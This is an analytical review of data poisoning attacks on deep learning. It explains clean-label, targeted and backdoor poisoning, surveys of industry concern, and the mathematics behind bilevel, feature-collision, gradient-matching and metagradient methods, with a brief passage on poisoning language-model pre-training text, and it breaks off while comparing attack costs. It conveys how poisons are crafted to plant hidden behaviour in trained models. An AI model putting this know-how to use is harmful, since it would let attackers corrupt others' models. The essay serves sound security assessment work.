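# Efficiency and general applicability of data poisoning attacks on deep learning

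## Data poisoning and what makes it a practical threat

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker changes part of a machine learning model's training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants after someone else trains it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu et al., 2025) lists two outcomes, lower accuracy or anomalous behaviour. The attacker acts before the model exists, unlike in the better-known attack of altering an input to fool a model already in use. The worry is greatest in deep learning, which uses large neural networks, because these networks need more data than anyone can check by hand. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2021) cites Open Images, with about 9 million samples, and the Amazon Products dataset, with 233 million. Both come from a wide range of web sources, many of them unknown.

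Suppose a company collects 50,000 photographs to train a model that sorts images into ten classes, including birds and dogs. An attacker wants the model to classify one particular photograph of a bird as a dog. The attacker alters 500 photographs of dogs so slightly that a person still sees ordinary dogs, and gets them into the collection. The company correctly labels them "dog" and trains its model. The model works about as well as it should on other pictures, but it classifies that bird as a dog. This is the standard experiment in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning* (Zheng and Li, 2021), which took its photographs from CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small images.

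In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) noted that an attacker could poison a company's training data without access to its computers, by leaving altered pictures on the web and waiting for a data-collecting bot to pick them up.

### The terms of an attack

The bird attack is a *targeted* attack, meant to change the model's output on one or a few chosen inputs, called targets. Such an attack can fail if the target image is altered. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target image left to right, one of the best-known attacks succeeded only 7% of the time. Getting a model to classify a living bird as a dog from any angle is therefore much harder than the example suggests.

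An *indiscriminate* attack is meant to lower the model's accuracy on everything the company's program recognizes, including birds and dogs. A *backdoor* attack makes the model misbehave whenever an input contains a chosen trigger. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that read a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign carried a small yellow sticker. A backdoor can affect many inputs, whereas the bird attack affects only one, but the attacker has to alter the training data and later the object in front of the camera. Zheng and Li use "poisoning" only for attacks without a trigger. Goldblum and colleagues cover both kinds as threats to datasets, and their wider usage is more convenient for comparing them because a backdoor attacker also corrupts training data.

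The attacker alters dog photographs rather than adding the bird photograph itself because the company does the labelling, as Zheng and Li point out, and would label the bird "bird". A *clean-label* attack avoids this problem by using altered examples that still look correctly labelled to a person. The attacker doesn't need to control the labelling, which makes the threat much more realistic.

Attacks published as clean-label can visibly alter images, so the poisoned images are worth checking by eye. Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced two such attacks and found that one had made a cat unrecognisable and the other had covered an aeroplane in heavy noise. The usual safeguard is a *perturbation bound*, the largest change allowed to any pixel or input value of a poisoned example. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. The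 attack that produced the noisy aeroplane had a bound of 25.5/255, a tenth of the full range.

A stated bound may not cover every change made to a picture. Zheng and Li set theirs at 8/255 or 16/255, with a small extra allowance for recolouring. In the bird experiments, they also blended a copy of the target, at 10% strength, into each poisoned picture before the main computation began. They reject the 30% blend used in earlier work because it can shift a pixel by 77 steps out of 255. By the same arithmetic, a 10% blend can shift one by about 25, so the total distance from the original photograph may well exceed the stated bound.

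The model that the company trains is the *victim* model. It usually doesn't exist yet at the time of the attack, so the attacker computes the poisons on a stand-in, the *surrogate* model. *Transferability* is how well poisons made with one model work on a different one. How much it matters depends on what the attacker knows. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the victim's weights, the numbers set by training. In a *gray-box* attack, the attacker knows only its architecture, the layout of the network, and in a *black-box* attack, neither. Zheng and Li call the gray-box assumption mild because few architectures reach high accuracy, so even a random guess may be similar to the victim's architecture. That seems fair for ordinary image classifiers, though the attacker is still guessing about somebody else's system.

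An attacker can plausibly have white-box knowledge because many companies start from a public network that others have already trained. A company may freeze this network, use it only to turn each photograph into a list of numbers (its *features*), and train a new last layer that sorts those lists into classes. An attacker who downloads the same public network then knows exactly how the company's model will represent the bird. The company may instead fine-tune the whole network on its own photographs, which changes the features during training. Or it may train from scratch, starting from random weights, so that the network learns its features from data that includes the poisons. An attack that works in the first of these three *training regimes* may fail completely in the last.

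The *poison budget* is how much training data the attacker may alter. In the bird example it is 500 photographs, or 1%. Papers often give only the percentage, but an assessor also needs the count, because the percentage alone is misleading. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the share at 1%, changed the size of the training set, and found that success rates moved with no consistent trend. The count also affects how practical an attack is. For a collection the size of Open Images, 1% would be some 90,000 pictures, which the attacker would have to make and place.

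Finally, the *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the victim model does what the attacker wanted. In each attempt, Zheng and Li retrain a model from scratch on the poisoned data and then check its answer on the target. In their gray-box tests, 88 of 90 attempts (97.8%) succeeded. These covered three architectures, with three target images for each architecture and ten retrainings for each target. The result is decent evidence that the attack does not depend on luck in training. It is much weaker evidence that the attack would work as well on other bird images, and no evidence that it would work on other pairs of classes, such as making a model classify a ship as a frog.

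### Two complaints about the earlier methods

Zheng and Li designed their attack to address two criticisms of earlier methods. The first is the amount of computation they require. Some treat poisoning as a *bilevel* problem, in which the attacker searches over possible poisons and judges each one by the training that would result. Others use *influence functions*, which statistically estimate how much a single training example affects a given prediction. Both approaches usually need second-order information, which means the attacker must calculate both the direction in which a small change pushes the model and how that direction itself shifts. This takes a great deal of computation on large networks and datasets.

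The second complaint is that the methods that need less computation work only in limited settings. They match features, which means altering the dog photographs until the network represents them much as it represents the bird. The match may not hold in another network, which has different features. These methods also need the altered pictures to come from the class the attacker wants the bird assigned to, in this case dogs. This rules out, for example, an attacker who wants a particular aeroplane to go unrecognised and can alter only pictures of other aeroplanes.

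Zheng and Li were promoting their own method, but their complaints about rival methods hold up because others had already made them. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu (2019) tried to fix feature matching so that it would work on unknown networks. In *MetaPoison*, Huang and Geiping (2020) solved an approximation of the bilevel problem, which most people had considered intractable for deep networks. They called their method "general-purpose" because it worked both in fine-tuning and in training from scratch, and for a variety of attacker goals. MetaPoison largely resolved the complaint about general applicability, but not the one about efficiency. Goldblum and colleagues note that it needs many graphics processors to run efficiently.

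The resources needed to make the poisons matter first in assessing the threat, because they determine who can attack. An attack that takes an evening on one machine has many more plausible attackers than one that requires a rack of processors and specialist staff.

Computational demands also limit which models and datasets an attacker can poison. In their survey, Goldblum and colleagues describe a bilevel method from 2017 that used so much memory that poisons were crafted one at a time, against a single-layer network. Three years later, a less demanding method called Witches' Brew made possible the first targeted poisoning of a model trained from scratch on ImageNet, a far larger image collection than CIFAR-10. Goldblum and colleagues still list attacks on industrial-scale problems as an open difficulty. However, a more efficient algorithm can make it feasible to poison a dataset previously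 judged too big, even if the attacker's hardware stays the same.

There is a less obvious effect, which is on the evidence itself. A researcher testing an attack pays for crafting the poisons and then again for retraining the victim, once per trial. So the trials are few. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that two of the most cited attacks rested on 30 and 50 trials per experiment, always with the same pre-trained models, and a third on ten trials for CIFAR-10. They measure uncertainty by the standard error

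$$\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/N},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed success rate and $N$ the number of trials. For an attack that works half the time, ten trials give a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and a hundred trials bring it down to 5. They settled on a hundred for most of their own tests, but in their most demanding setting they could afford only 25. None of this arithmetic covers the choice of pictures, either. If every trial uses the same pair of classes, more trials only give a more precise answer about that pair.

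Attack success rates are hard to generalise when the experiments behind them are narrow. One attack was tested mostly on frogs and aeroplanes, and another only on ships and frogs. When Schwarzschild and colleagues chose the classes at random, the success rates changed dramatically. They report that success also depends on the victim's architecture and training procedure. A success rate of 90% on one network, one pair of classes and one training procedure therefore doesn't show how vulnerable a different system is, and neither would a low rate.

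### What practitioners have reported

Many of the academic papers cite industry's fears as their motivation, usually by referring to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). *Adversarial Machine Learning* reports interviews in which Microsoft staff asked 28 organisations which attack on machine learning would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning. Model stealing came second with six, and "backdoored ML", listed as a separate category, got four. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer about their defences, 22 had no adequate tools.

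Schwarzschild and colleagues and Goldblum and colleagues both later cited this survey for the claim that organisations are "significantly more afraid" of poisoning than of other threats. Ten votes against six is thin support for that claim. The published votes also add up to 29, although each of the 28 organisations had one choice, and 22 of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields. The survey is still useful as history. Siva Kumar and colleagues suspect that the fear was partly due to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting abuse within a day of its launch. Those users corrupted Tay just by talking to it, without computing anything.

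A larger survey, reported in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), found less concern about poisoning. Only seven of the 139 practitioners named it when asked openly about their main security challenges. Two of the 139 (1.4%) described an actual case, one of them only vaguely. The other said that a partner firm's employees, who labeled training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. When practitioners explained why poisoning was irrelevant to them, the most common reason was that outsiders could not access the training data (14 mentions). Only three mentions concerned the difficulty of the attack.

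The newest large survey, by contrast, suggests that data poisoning is already common. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) reports that 26% of 3,001 information security staff in Britain and the United States said their business had suffered AI data poisoning in the past twelve months. Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) repeats this as a count of organisations "victimized", but the figure deserves more suspicion. A seller of compliance software commissioned the poll, the answers are self-reported, and only 19% of respondents reported ransomware, which is far easier to notice. Many respondents probably used the term "data poisoning" more loosely than researchers do. The poll is reasonable evidence that security staff are concerned about poisoning, but it is a poor measure of how often poisoning happens.

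More recent academic work has not settled the matter. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that concern about attacks on machine learning was associated with a background in security, not in machine learning, but they surveyed only twelve people, some of them recruited at a cybersecurity conference in 2023. Specialists also disagree about how practical poisoning is, though neither side's argument depends on how much processor time an attack takes. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, calls the poisoning of web-scale datasets "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (2025) questions whether attackers can reach the training data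 of large language models at all, because developers control and clean it so closely.

An assessor can evaluate a published attack by asking four questions in order. The first is what the attacker has to compute and what resources that takes. The second is how far the reported success carries over to other training regimes, goals, architectures and kinds of data. The third is whether the attack still works under ordinary training and against the defences a victim might use. The last is whether the attacker's main obstacle was ever computation, rather than access to the data.

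## Finding out what an attack has to compute

In the bird example, the attacker has to decide how to change 500 dog photographs so that a model trained on them will classify one bird as a dog. The company's training program adjusts the model's weights to lower the *training loss*, a number that measures how badly the model does on the whole collection. The attacker cares about a different loss, measured only on the bird photograph, with "dog" counted as the right answer. Call the weights $\theta$, the altered photographs $x_p$, and the two losses $L_{\text{train}}$ and $L_{\text{adv}}$. The attacker's problem is then

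$$\min_{x_p}\; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(x_p)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(x_p)=\arg\min_{\theta}\, L_{\text{train}}(\theta,x_p).$$

This is the bilevel problem. The attacker minimises one loss over the photographs, and the weights in that loss come from the company minimising another. The perturbation bound limits which $x_p$ the attacker may choose. The formula doesn't depend on dogs, features or a training regime. For a different goal, such as an indiscriminate attack, the attacker only has to replace $L_{\text{adv}}$, so an attack that fully solved this problem would be general-purpose. Published attacks differ mainly in how much of the problem they give up to save computation.

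A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 colour values, so 500 of them contain about 1.5 million. Changing each value in turn and retraining to see the effect would take about 1.5 million training runs for a single round of adjustments. A *gradient* provides the same information all at once by listing how fast $L_{\text{adv}}$ would rise or fall as each value changed. This gradient is difficult to compute because the poisons' pixels affect $L_{\text{adv}}$ only through training.

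Training moves the weights in small steps, $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_k,x_p)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Changing one pixel of a poison slightly alters the first step, so the second step starts from a slightly different place, and so on to the last step, $T$. The chain rule, applied to the whole sequence, gives

$$\nabla_{x_p}L_{\text{adv}}=-\alpha\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}M_k\,(I-\alpha H_{k+1})\cdots(I-\alpha H_{T-1})\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_T).$$

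Here $M_k$ is the *mixed* second derivative of the training loss, taken once with respect to the pixels and once with respect to the weights. It measures how changing a pixel changes the poisons' contribution to the weight gradient at step $k$. $H_k$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights alone, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each term of the sum is the disturbance introduced at one step, carried through all the later steps.

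A computer evaluates this sum from the last step backwards, so it needs the weights from every step in reverse order. Huang and Geiping's victims train for 200 *epochs*, or passes through the data, in batches of 125 pictures, which makes 80,000 steps. For a network with ten million weights, at four bytes each, the saved weights alone would fill about 3.2 terabytes. The most direct method also saves every intermediate result within each step. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) puts that method's storage needs at terabytes even for MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits that researchers treat as a toy problem.

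### Running training backwards, or assuming it has finished

Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, avoided the storage in two ways. They stopped the inner training early, after at most 200 steps in their spam and malware tests, and they recomputed the earlier weights while working backward through the training steps instead of saving them. If a training step subtracted a multiple of some gradient from the weights, adding the same amount back should restore the previous weights.

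The restoration is only approximate for plain gradient descent. Undoing a step exactly requires the gradient at the earlier weights. The attacker no longer has those weights, and the published algorithm uses the gradient at the later ones instead. Engstrom and colleagues decided against reversal, pointing out that simple training methods are not reversible and that numerical precision causes problems in practice.

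The experiments were also small. In the spam and malware tests, Muñoz-González and colleagues used 100 training examples and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. They added a proof of concept against a convolutional network, the usual type for images. They optimised one poison at a time and started from copies of training examples with changed labels, so an assessor can learn little from their results about clean-label attacks. Huang and Geiping later judged that the method does not work on deep networks.

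The other early approach was to assume that training has finished. At a minimum of the training loss the weights stop moving, so $M_k$ and $H_k$ are the same at every step. If the loss is bowl-shaped and the steps are small enough, the long sum then converges to

$$-M\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}},$$

which contains no history of training at all. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, obtained this formula, up to a constant, by adapting a classic technique from statistics. Muñoz-González and colleagues give the same expression for earlier attacks on simpler kinds of model.

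The formula takes a lot of memory and time to compute because of the inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$. For a network with a million weights, $H$ has a trillion entries, or about 4 terabytes, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Koh and Liang need only the product of the inverse and one vector, which they approximate without forming the Hessian, by repeatedly multiplying it by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. A faster variant uses one randomly chosen training example per multiplication. For a linear classifier on handwritten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of actually removing an example and retraining.

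Deep networks break both of the formula's assumptions, since their loss has many minima and training usually stops before reaching one. Koh and Liang found that the estimates remained informative for a convolutional network, but they tested this by removing an example and continuing training from the finished weights for 30,000 steps. The test doesn't cover a victim that starts again from random weights, which may end up with very different final weights. According to Shafahi and colleagues, Koh and Liang demonstrated their attack only on a victim that retrained just its last layer. That layer is a linear classifier, so its loss has roughly the shape the formula assumes.

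### Matching features

Shafahi and colleagues dropped the inner training problem altogether. Write $\phi$ for the part of the network that turns a picture into features, $x_t$ for the bird and $x_b$ for an unaltered dog photograph. Their *feature collision* attack solves

$$\min_{x_p}\;\|\phi(x_p)-\phi(x_t)\|^2+\beta\,\|x_p-x_b\|^2.$$

The first term pulls the poison towards the bird in feature space. The second keeps it looking like the original dog, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. Because the weights inside $\phi$ never change, each adjustment takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The attacker does not have to simulate training and needs nothing from the victim's dataset except the dog photograph.

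The attack relies on how the victim labels the poison and trains on it. The company labels the poison "dog", but its features lie among those of birds. If the company trains only a new last layer, the boundary between the two classes has to shift to put the poison on the dog side, and the bird next to it ends up on that side too. Shafahi and colleagues measured this shift in an experiment with dogs and fish, where adding one poison turned the boundary by 23 degrees on average. They attribute the ease of the attack to the last layer having 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 training pictures, which made it certain to fit every picture, including the poison. A last layer trained on far more pictures than it has weights would not be forced to fit the poison.

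When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers, the decision boundary hardly moved. Instead, the early layers changed so that the poison's features moved away from the target's and back to those of its own class. This happened even though the network started from pre-trained weights and used a very low learning rate. Feature collision therefore depends on a feature extractor that stays nearly fixed during training, and even fine-tuning can change it too much. They got round the problem partly by using about 50 poisons and blending a faint copy of the target into each.

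Using several poisons also helps when the attacker doesn't know the victim's features. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* describes the typical result as poisons that surround the target in feature space, so that the boundary has to take in the whole group. Zhu turned this into an explicit aim, the *convex polytope* attack. The attacker adjusts the poisons $x_1,\dots,x_n$ until the target's features are a weighted average of theirs:

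$$\phi(x_t)\approx\sum_{j=1}^{n}c_j\,\phi(x_j),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\quad \sum_j c_j=1.$$

If this holds exactly, a linear last layer that puts every poison on the dog side must put the target there too, because the layer's score for an average of points is the average of their scores, and an average of positive numbers is positive. Individual poisons no longer have to closely match the target's features, which leaves room for features to differ between networks. Zhu looks for poisons that enclose the target in the feature spaces of several surrogates at once, hoping that they will also enclose it in the victim's.

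The method doesn't seem to need the victim's feature lists to be as long as the surrogates', although Zheng and Li object that it does. The averaging condition applies within each network separately, and Zhu rescales the distances because feature lists differ in length and size between networks. A sounder objection is that the victim's features may not enclose the target, especially if training on the poisons changes those features. Both attacks can also only pull the target towards the label the poisons carry, so the poisons have to come from the class the attacker wants.

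### Looking two steps ahead

Huang and Geiping went back to the bilevel problem. In MetaPoison, the attacker takes a partly trained surrogate, simulates two further training steps on data that includes the poisons, and checks the loss on the target:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_0,x_p),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_1,x_p).$$

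The attacker then changes the poisons in the direction that lowers $L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2)$. Computing this direction requires the long sum from the exact gradient, with $T=2$. Zheng and Li report that the code simplifies the sum further by leaving out the poisons' direct effect on the second step, so only one mixed derivative remains.

Two steps are a tiny part of 80,000, and poisons that work two steps ahead at one moment in one training run could easily be useless at another. Huang and Geiping therefore use 24 surrogates at different stages of training, from near the start to near epoch 24. To adjust the poisons, they average the attacker's loss over all 24 surrogates, and after each adjustment they train every surrogate for another epoch. A surrogate that reaches the end of the range starts again with new random weights, so over the 60 adjustments the poisons are optimized against many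 different networks, each at many stages.

Huang and Geiping give several reasons why two steps work better than a long simulation. They cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the error from stopping early shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so the first few already capture most of the gradient. Rounding errors, meanwhile, grow with every step. Their strongest reason concerns what the attacker doesn't know. The victim's starting weights are random, and so is the order in which training uses the photographs. What the attacker wants to lower is the average

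$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{start, order}}\big[L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_T)\big],$$

taken over all the ways the victim's training might go. An exact gradient for one network tells the attacker how to exploit that particular run. Poisons made this way *overfit*, meaning that they suit the network they were computed on and fail on a new one. Huang and Geiping saw this overfitting when they used a single surrogate. Simulating only two steps leaves less detail to overfit to, and the changing surrogates provide a rough sample of the average.

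The argument gives good reason to think that relying on one network is dangerous, but weaker reason to think that exact gradients are harmful. An attacker with enough compute for exact gradients could also compute each one on a new training run. In 2020 nobody could do that for deep networks, so it was hard to tell whether the problem was exactness or reliance on one network.

### Matching gradients

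MetaPoison still needs many surrogates, and each of them has to process clean data along with the poisons. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, removed most of this work with a simpler idea. If the attacker could put the bird into the collection labelled "dog", every training step on it would push the weights in the direction that lowers $L_{\text{adv}}$. The attacker can't do that, but can alter dog photographs so that training on *them* pushes the weights in a similar direction. Write $L_p$ for the training loss on the poisons alone. The attacker minimises

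$$1-\frac{\big\langle\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}},\,\nabla_\theta L_p\big\rangle}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\|\;\|\nabla_\theta L_p\|}.$$

The fraction is the *cosine similarity* of the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Geiping and colleagues first considered making the gradients equal, but gradient lengths vary too much during training for any poison to match them, so they matched only the direction.

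The attacker needs only one trained network, whose weights stay fixed, and the poisoned part of the dataset. Each adjustment to the poisons requires differentiating their weight gradient once with respect to their pixels. The comparison uses the weights of every layer, so unlike feature collision, it accounts for changes to the early layers that defeat a match in the last one. When Geiping and colleagues put the feature-collision objective into their procedure and trained victims from scratch, the attack worked about half the time on a 6-layer network and almost never on an 18-layer one.

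To see why aligned gradients should help, suppose that the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ changes at a limited rate, with constant $C$. One step of the victim's training then changes the attacker's loss by at most

$$-\alpha\,\big\langle\nabla L_{\text{adv}},\nabla L_{\text{train}}\big\rangle+\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2C\,\|\nabla L_{\text{train}}\|^2.$$

When the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the first term is negative, and for small enough steps it outweighs the second. The victim lowers the attacker's loss simply by lowering its own. Geiping and colleagues build a proposition on this. If the steps are small enough, each one reduces $L_{\text{adv}}$. If the cosine similarity also stays above some fixed positive value from some point onwards, the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ shrinks to zero. (Their printed limit on the step size has the ratio of the two gradient lengths the other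 way up from what the inequality requires. This looks like a slip, and the argument about descent survives it.)

The proposition doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds. A gradient of zero means only that the attacker's loss has levelled off, possibly at a value where the model still classifies the bird as a bird. The proposition also concerns the gradient of the whole training loss, but the attacker aligns only the poisons' share of it. When the budget is 1%, most of that gradient comes from clean photographs.

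Geiping and colleagues say their strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned as the victim trains. They align the gradients at one set of weights, from an already trained network, while the victim starts from random weights and passes through thousands of others. Their theoretical reason for optimism is the limiting case with no perturbation bound, where the best poison would be the bird photograph itself and its gradient would match at all weights. A bounded poison lies somewhere between the bird photograph and an ordinary dog photograph, and no theorem establishes how close it is to the bird.

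They instead trained an 18-layer network on poisoned data and another on clean data, and measured the average similarity between the attacker's gradient and the gradient of each training batch. The similarity was positive for both networks early in training, then turned negative for the clean one and stayed positive for the poisoned one. This is good evidence for the mechanism, particularly since the batches also contained clean photographs. But it comes from one architecture, and the average over an epoch can be positive even if the similarity was negative at many individual steps.

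Gradient matching also assumes that the attacker can change inputs by small amounts, which isn't possible with words as it is with pixels. *Winter Soldier* (2025) adapts the method to the text used in language-model pre-training by optimising probabilities over tokens (words or pieces of words) and then sampling text from them. The sampled text may match the desired gradient less well than the probabilities did, a source of failure that image attacks don't have.

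### Replacing the second derivative with a subtraction

Zheng and Li start from the weights the attacker would like the victim to have. Moving a small distance $\alpha$ along the downward slope of the attacker's loss gives the desired update,

$$\delta_\theta=-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}.$$

Training will tend to make this move only if it improves the fit to the training data, or at least doesn't worsen it. Zheng and Li treat this as a necessary condition and derive a rule for changing the poisons. The attacker computes the gradient of the poisons' loss with respect to their *pixels* twice, once at the current weights and once at the desired weights, and moves the pixels in the direction

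$$-\Big(\nabla_{x_p}L_p(\theta+\delta_\theta,x_p)-\nabla_{x_p}L_p(\theta,x_p)\Big).$$

This makes the poisons fit better at the desired weights relative to the current ones. Both gradients are the ordinary kind that any deep learning program computes, which is why Zheng and Li call the method first-order.

The difference between two nearby gradients is also a standard way to estimate a second derivative. When $\delta_\theta$ is small, the direction above is approximately $\alpha M\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}$, where $M$ is now the mixed second derivative of the poisons' loss. Zheng and Li prove this, and also that, to a first approximation, moving the pixels along $M\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}$ cannot raise the attacker's loss over one training step. They describe this as "theoretically-guaranteed performance", which overstates the result, because the guarantee covers only one small step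 from fixed weights.

The same expression comes from a much shorter route. Take the inner product of the two gradients in *Witches' Brew*, without dividing by their lengths, and differentiate it with respect to the poisons' pixels. The target's gradient doesn't depend on those pixels, so

$$\nabla_{x_p}\big\langle\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}},\,\nabla_\theta L_p\big\rangle=M\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}.$$

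Zheng and Li's attack is therefore closely related to Geiping and colleagues' gradient matching, but it increases the unnormalised inner product rather than the cosine, and it estimates the derivative by subtraction rather than computing it directly. Zheng and Li measured their attack's running time against MetaPoison's, and they compare it with feature collision and the convex polytope only by argument. They report no comparison with gradient matching, so their results don't show whether these differences are improvements.

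The lack of normalisation could matter because an inner product equals the cosine multiplied by the two lengths. An attacker can therefore increase it just by making the poisons' gradient longer, for example by making the poisons harder for the model to fit. Longer gradients help the attacker by changing the weights more, but they may also push the weights in many unwanted directions.

Both methods are also related to influence functions. Leaving $H^{-1}$ out of Koh and Liang's formula gives $-M\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}$, the same direction with the opposite sign because the attacker moves against it. The Hessian accounts for how the rest of the training data resists a change in the weights, and leaving it out can get the sign of an effect wrong. Koh and Liang showed this in a related calculation, which estimated how individual training images affected a linear classifier of handwritten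 1s and 7s on one test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed to help, although many of them did harm. Their example was somewhat special, since pixel values are never negative.

The calculation is easy to follow for a model with one weight $w$ and one input $x$, which predicts $wx$. Its loss on an example with label $y$ is $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, and its current weight is $w=1$. The poison has input 2 and label 2, so the model already fits it exactly. The target has input 1, so the model predicts 1, but the attacker wants it to predict 3.

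The gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the weight is $(1-3)\times1=-2$. With $\alpha=0.01$, the desired update is $+0.02$, which takes the weight to 1.02. The gradient of the poison's loss with respect to its input is $(wx_p-y_p)\,w$, which is 0 at $w=1$ and $0.04\times1.02=0.0408$ at $w=1.02$. The attacker moves the input against this difference, so the input should decrease. Dividing the difference by $-\alpha$ gives an estimated slope of −4.08 for the inner product. The exact value is $M\nabla_wL_{\text{adv}}=(2wx_p-y_p)\times(-2)=-4$, so the estimate is 2% too large in magnitude.

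Suppose the perturbation bound allows a change of 0.1. The attacker lowers the poison's input to 1.9 and leaves its label at 2. To predict 2 from an input of 1.9, the model needs a larger weight, which also raises its prediction for the target. One training step on the poison, with a step size of 0.1, raises the weight from 1 to 1.019 and lowers the attacker's loss from 2 to about 1.96. If the victim trained on this poison alone until it fitted perfectly, the weight would be $2/1.9\approx1.05$. This change is in the right direction, but the perturbation bound keeps the weight far from the 3 the attacker wants.

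The exact bilevel gradient is easy to find here because the fully trained weight is $2/x_p$. The attacker's loss then has a slope of $+1$ with respect to the poison's input, so an exact method also lowers the input. Leaving out the Hessian, which is $x_p^2=4$, gives a slope of 4 instead. This omission changes only the size of the gradient when there is a single weight, but it also changes the direction when there are millions. Gradient matching would not work in this example because the cosine of two single numbers can only be 1 or −1, so there is no slope to follow.

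Zheng and Li average their estimate over eight surrogates, which continue training on the poisoned data between adjustments. In their timings, the attack took roughly half as long as MetaPoison on the larger networks. MetaPoison also never forms or inverts a Hessian, so the saving comes from shorter calculations. Muñoz-González and colleagues had already given the subtraction in 2017 as a way of multiplying $M$ by a vector. The label "first-order" is not much help to an assessor, because Huang and Geiping use it for MetaPoison too. An assessor can learn more by asking how many training steps the attacker has to simulate, on how many surrogates, and whether the calculation involves the clean data.

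### Exact gradients in 2025

In 2020, both MetaPoison and *Witches' Brew* justified their approximations by calling the direct solution intractable for deep networks. That is no longer true in general. Engstrom and colleagues' REPLAY algorithm computes *metagradients*, which are exact gradients through an entire training run. It saves the weights at a few points and recreates the others when needed by repeating training from the nearest saved point. This works because they fix all randomness in the run, so each repetition is identical.

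The number of saved states grows roughly as $k\log_kT$, where $T$ is the number of training steps and $k$ is a number the user chooses. The computation includes about $1+\log_kT$ training runs. With 1,024 steps and $k=32$, it takes three runs and saves around 64 states, while the simpler method would save all 1,024. The backward calculation adds further computation, because differentiating through a training step takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass.

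Exact gradients were of little use at first. With standard training procedures they were often infinite, and even the finite ones poorly predicted the effect of changing the data. Engstrom and colleagues attribute this to a jagged relationship between training data and final model, in which the slope at one point is a poor guide to what happens nearby. They smoothed this relationship by changing the training procedure, for instance by moving the layers that normalise the network's internal values and scaling down its final output. An attacker can't make such changes to somebody else's training.

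They then tested an indiscriminate attack on CIFAR-10. Altering 1,000 of 40,000 training images (2.5%) reduced accuracy from 92% to 78%, while the best previous attack reduced it by less than one percentage point under the same rules. The same poisons also reduced accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6% in the corresponding ordinary training procedure. So the smooth version can serve as a surrogate for a more realistic victim, at least when the two are otherwise alike.

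This result also helps to answer the question that MetaPoison left open. Engstrom and colleagues trained a new model from random weights on newly shuffled data for each adjustment of the poisons, so successive runs sampled the average over training runs, which is what matters to the attacker. Although each gradient was exact for its own run, the poisons still worked on new models. Overfitting therefore seems to come from reusing the same network, and short simulations mainly let the attacker use more networks with the same amount of computation.

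The test also favoured the attacker in other ways. The attacker knew the training data and the training procedure, and could change labels and set pixels to any valid value. The test provides no evidence about clean-label attacks, and it doesn't show that exact gradients would beat gradient matching on a single target. The largest model for which Engstrom and colleagues computed metagradients had 2 billion parameters, but there they were selecting useful data for fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning trained only a small set of added weights.

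Exact methods are now practical for small models trained from scratch and for some fine-tuning of larger ones. They remain impractical for most attackers against large models trained from scratch, because each adjustment of the poisons takes several times as much computation as training the victim, and the attacker must make many adjustments in sequence. Engstrom and colleagues suggest using small stand-in models to reduce the computation, but their poisoning experiment did not test whether poisons made this way work on a much larger victim.

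## Putting published costs on one scale

An assessor who knows what an attack computes still has to find out how long the computation takes and how much money that would cost. Authors measure this in different units, and the choice of unit can make an expensive attack look cheap. Huang and Geiping count forward and backward passes through the network for each poison. MetaPoison simulates 2 training steps, differentiating through them doubles the work, and the attacker repeats this for 60 adjustments on 24 surrogates:

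$$2\times2\times60\times24=5{,}760.$$

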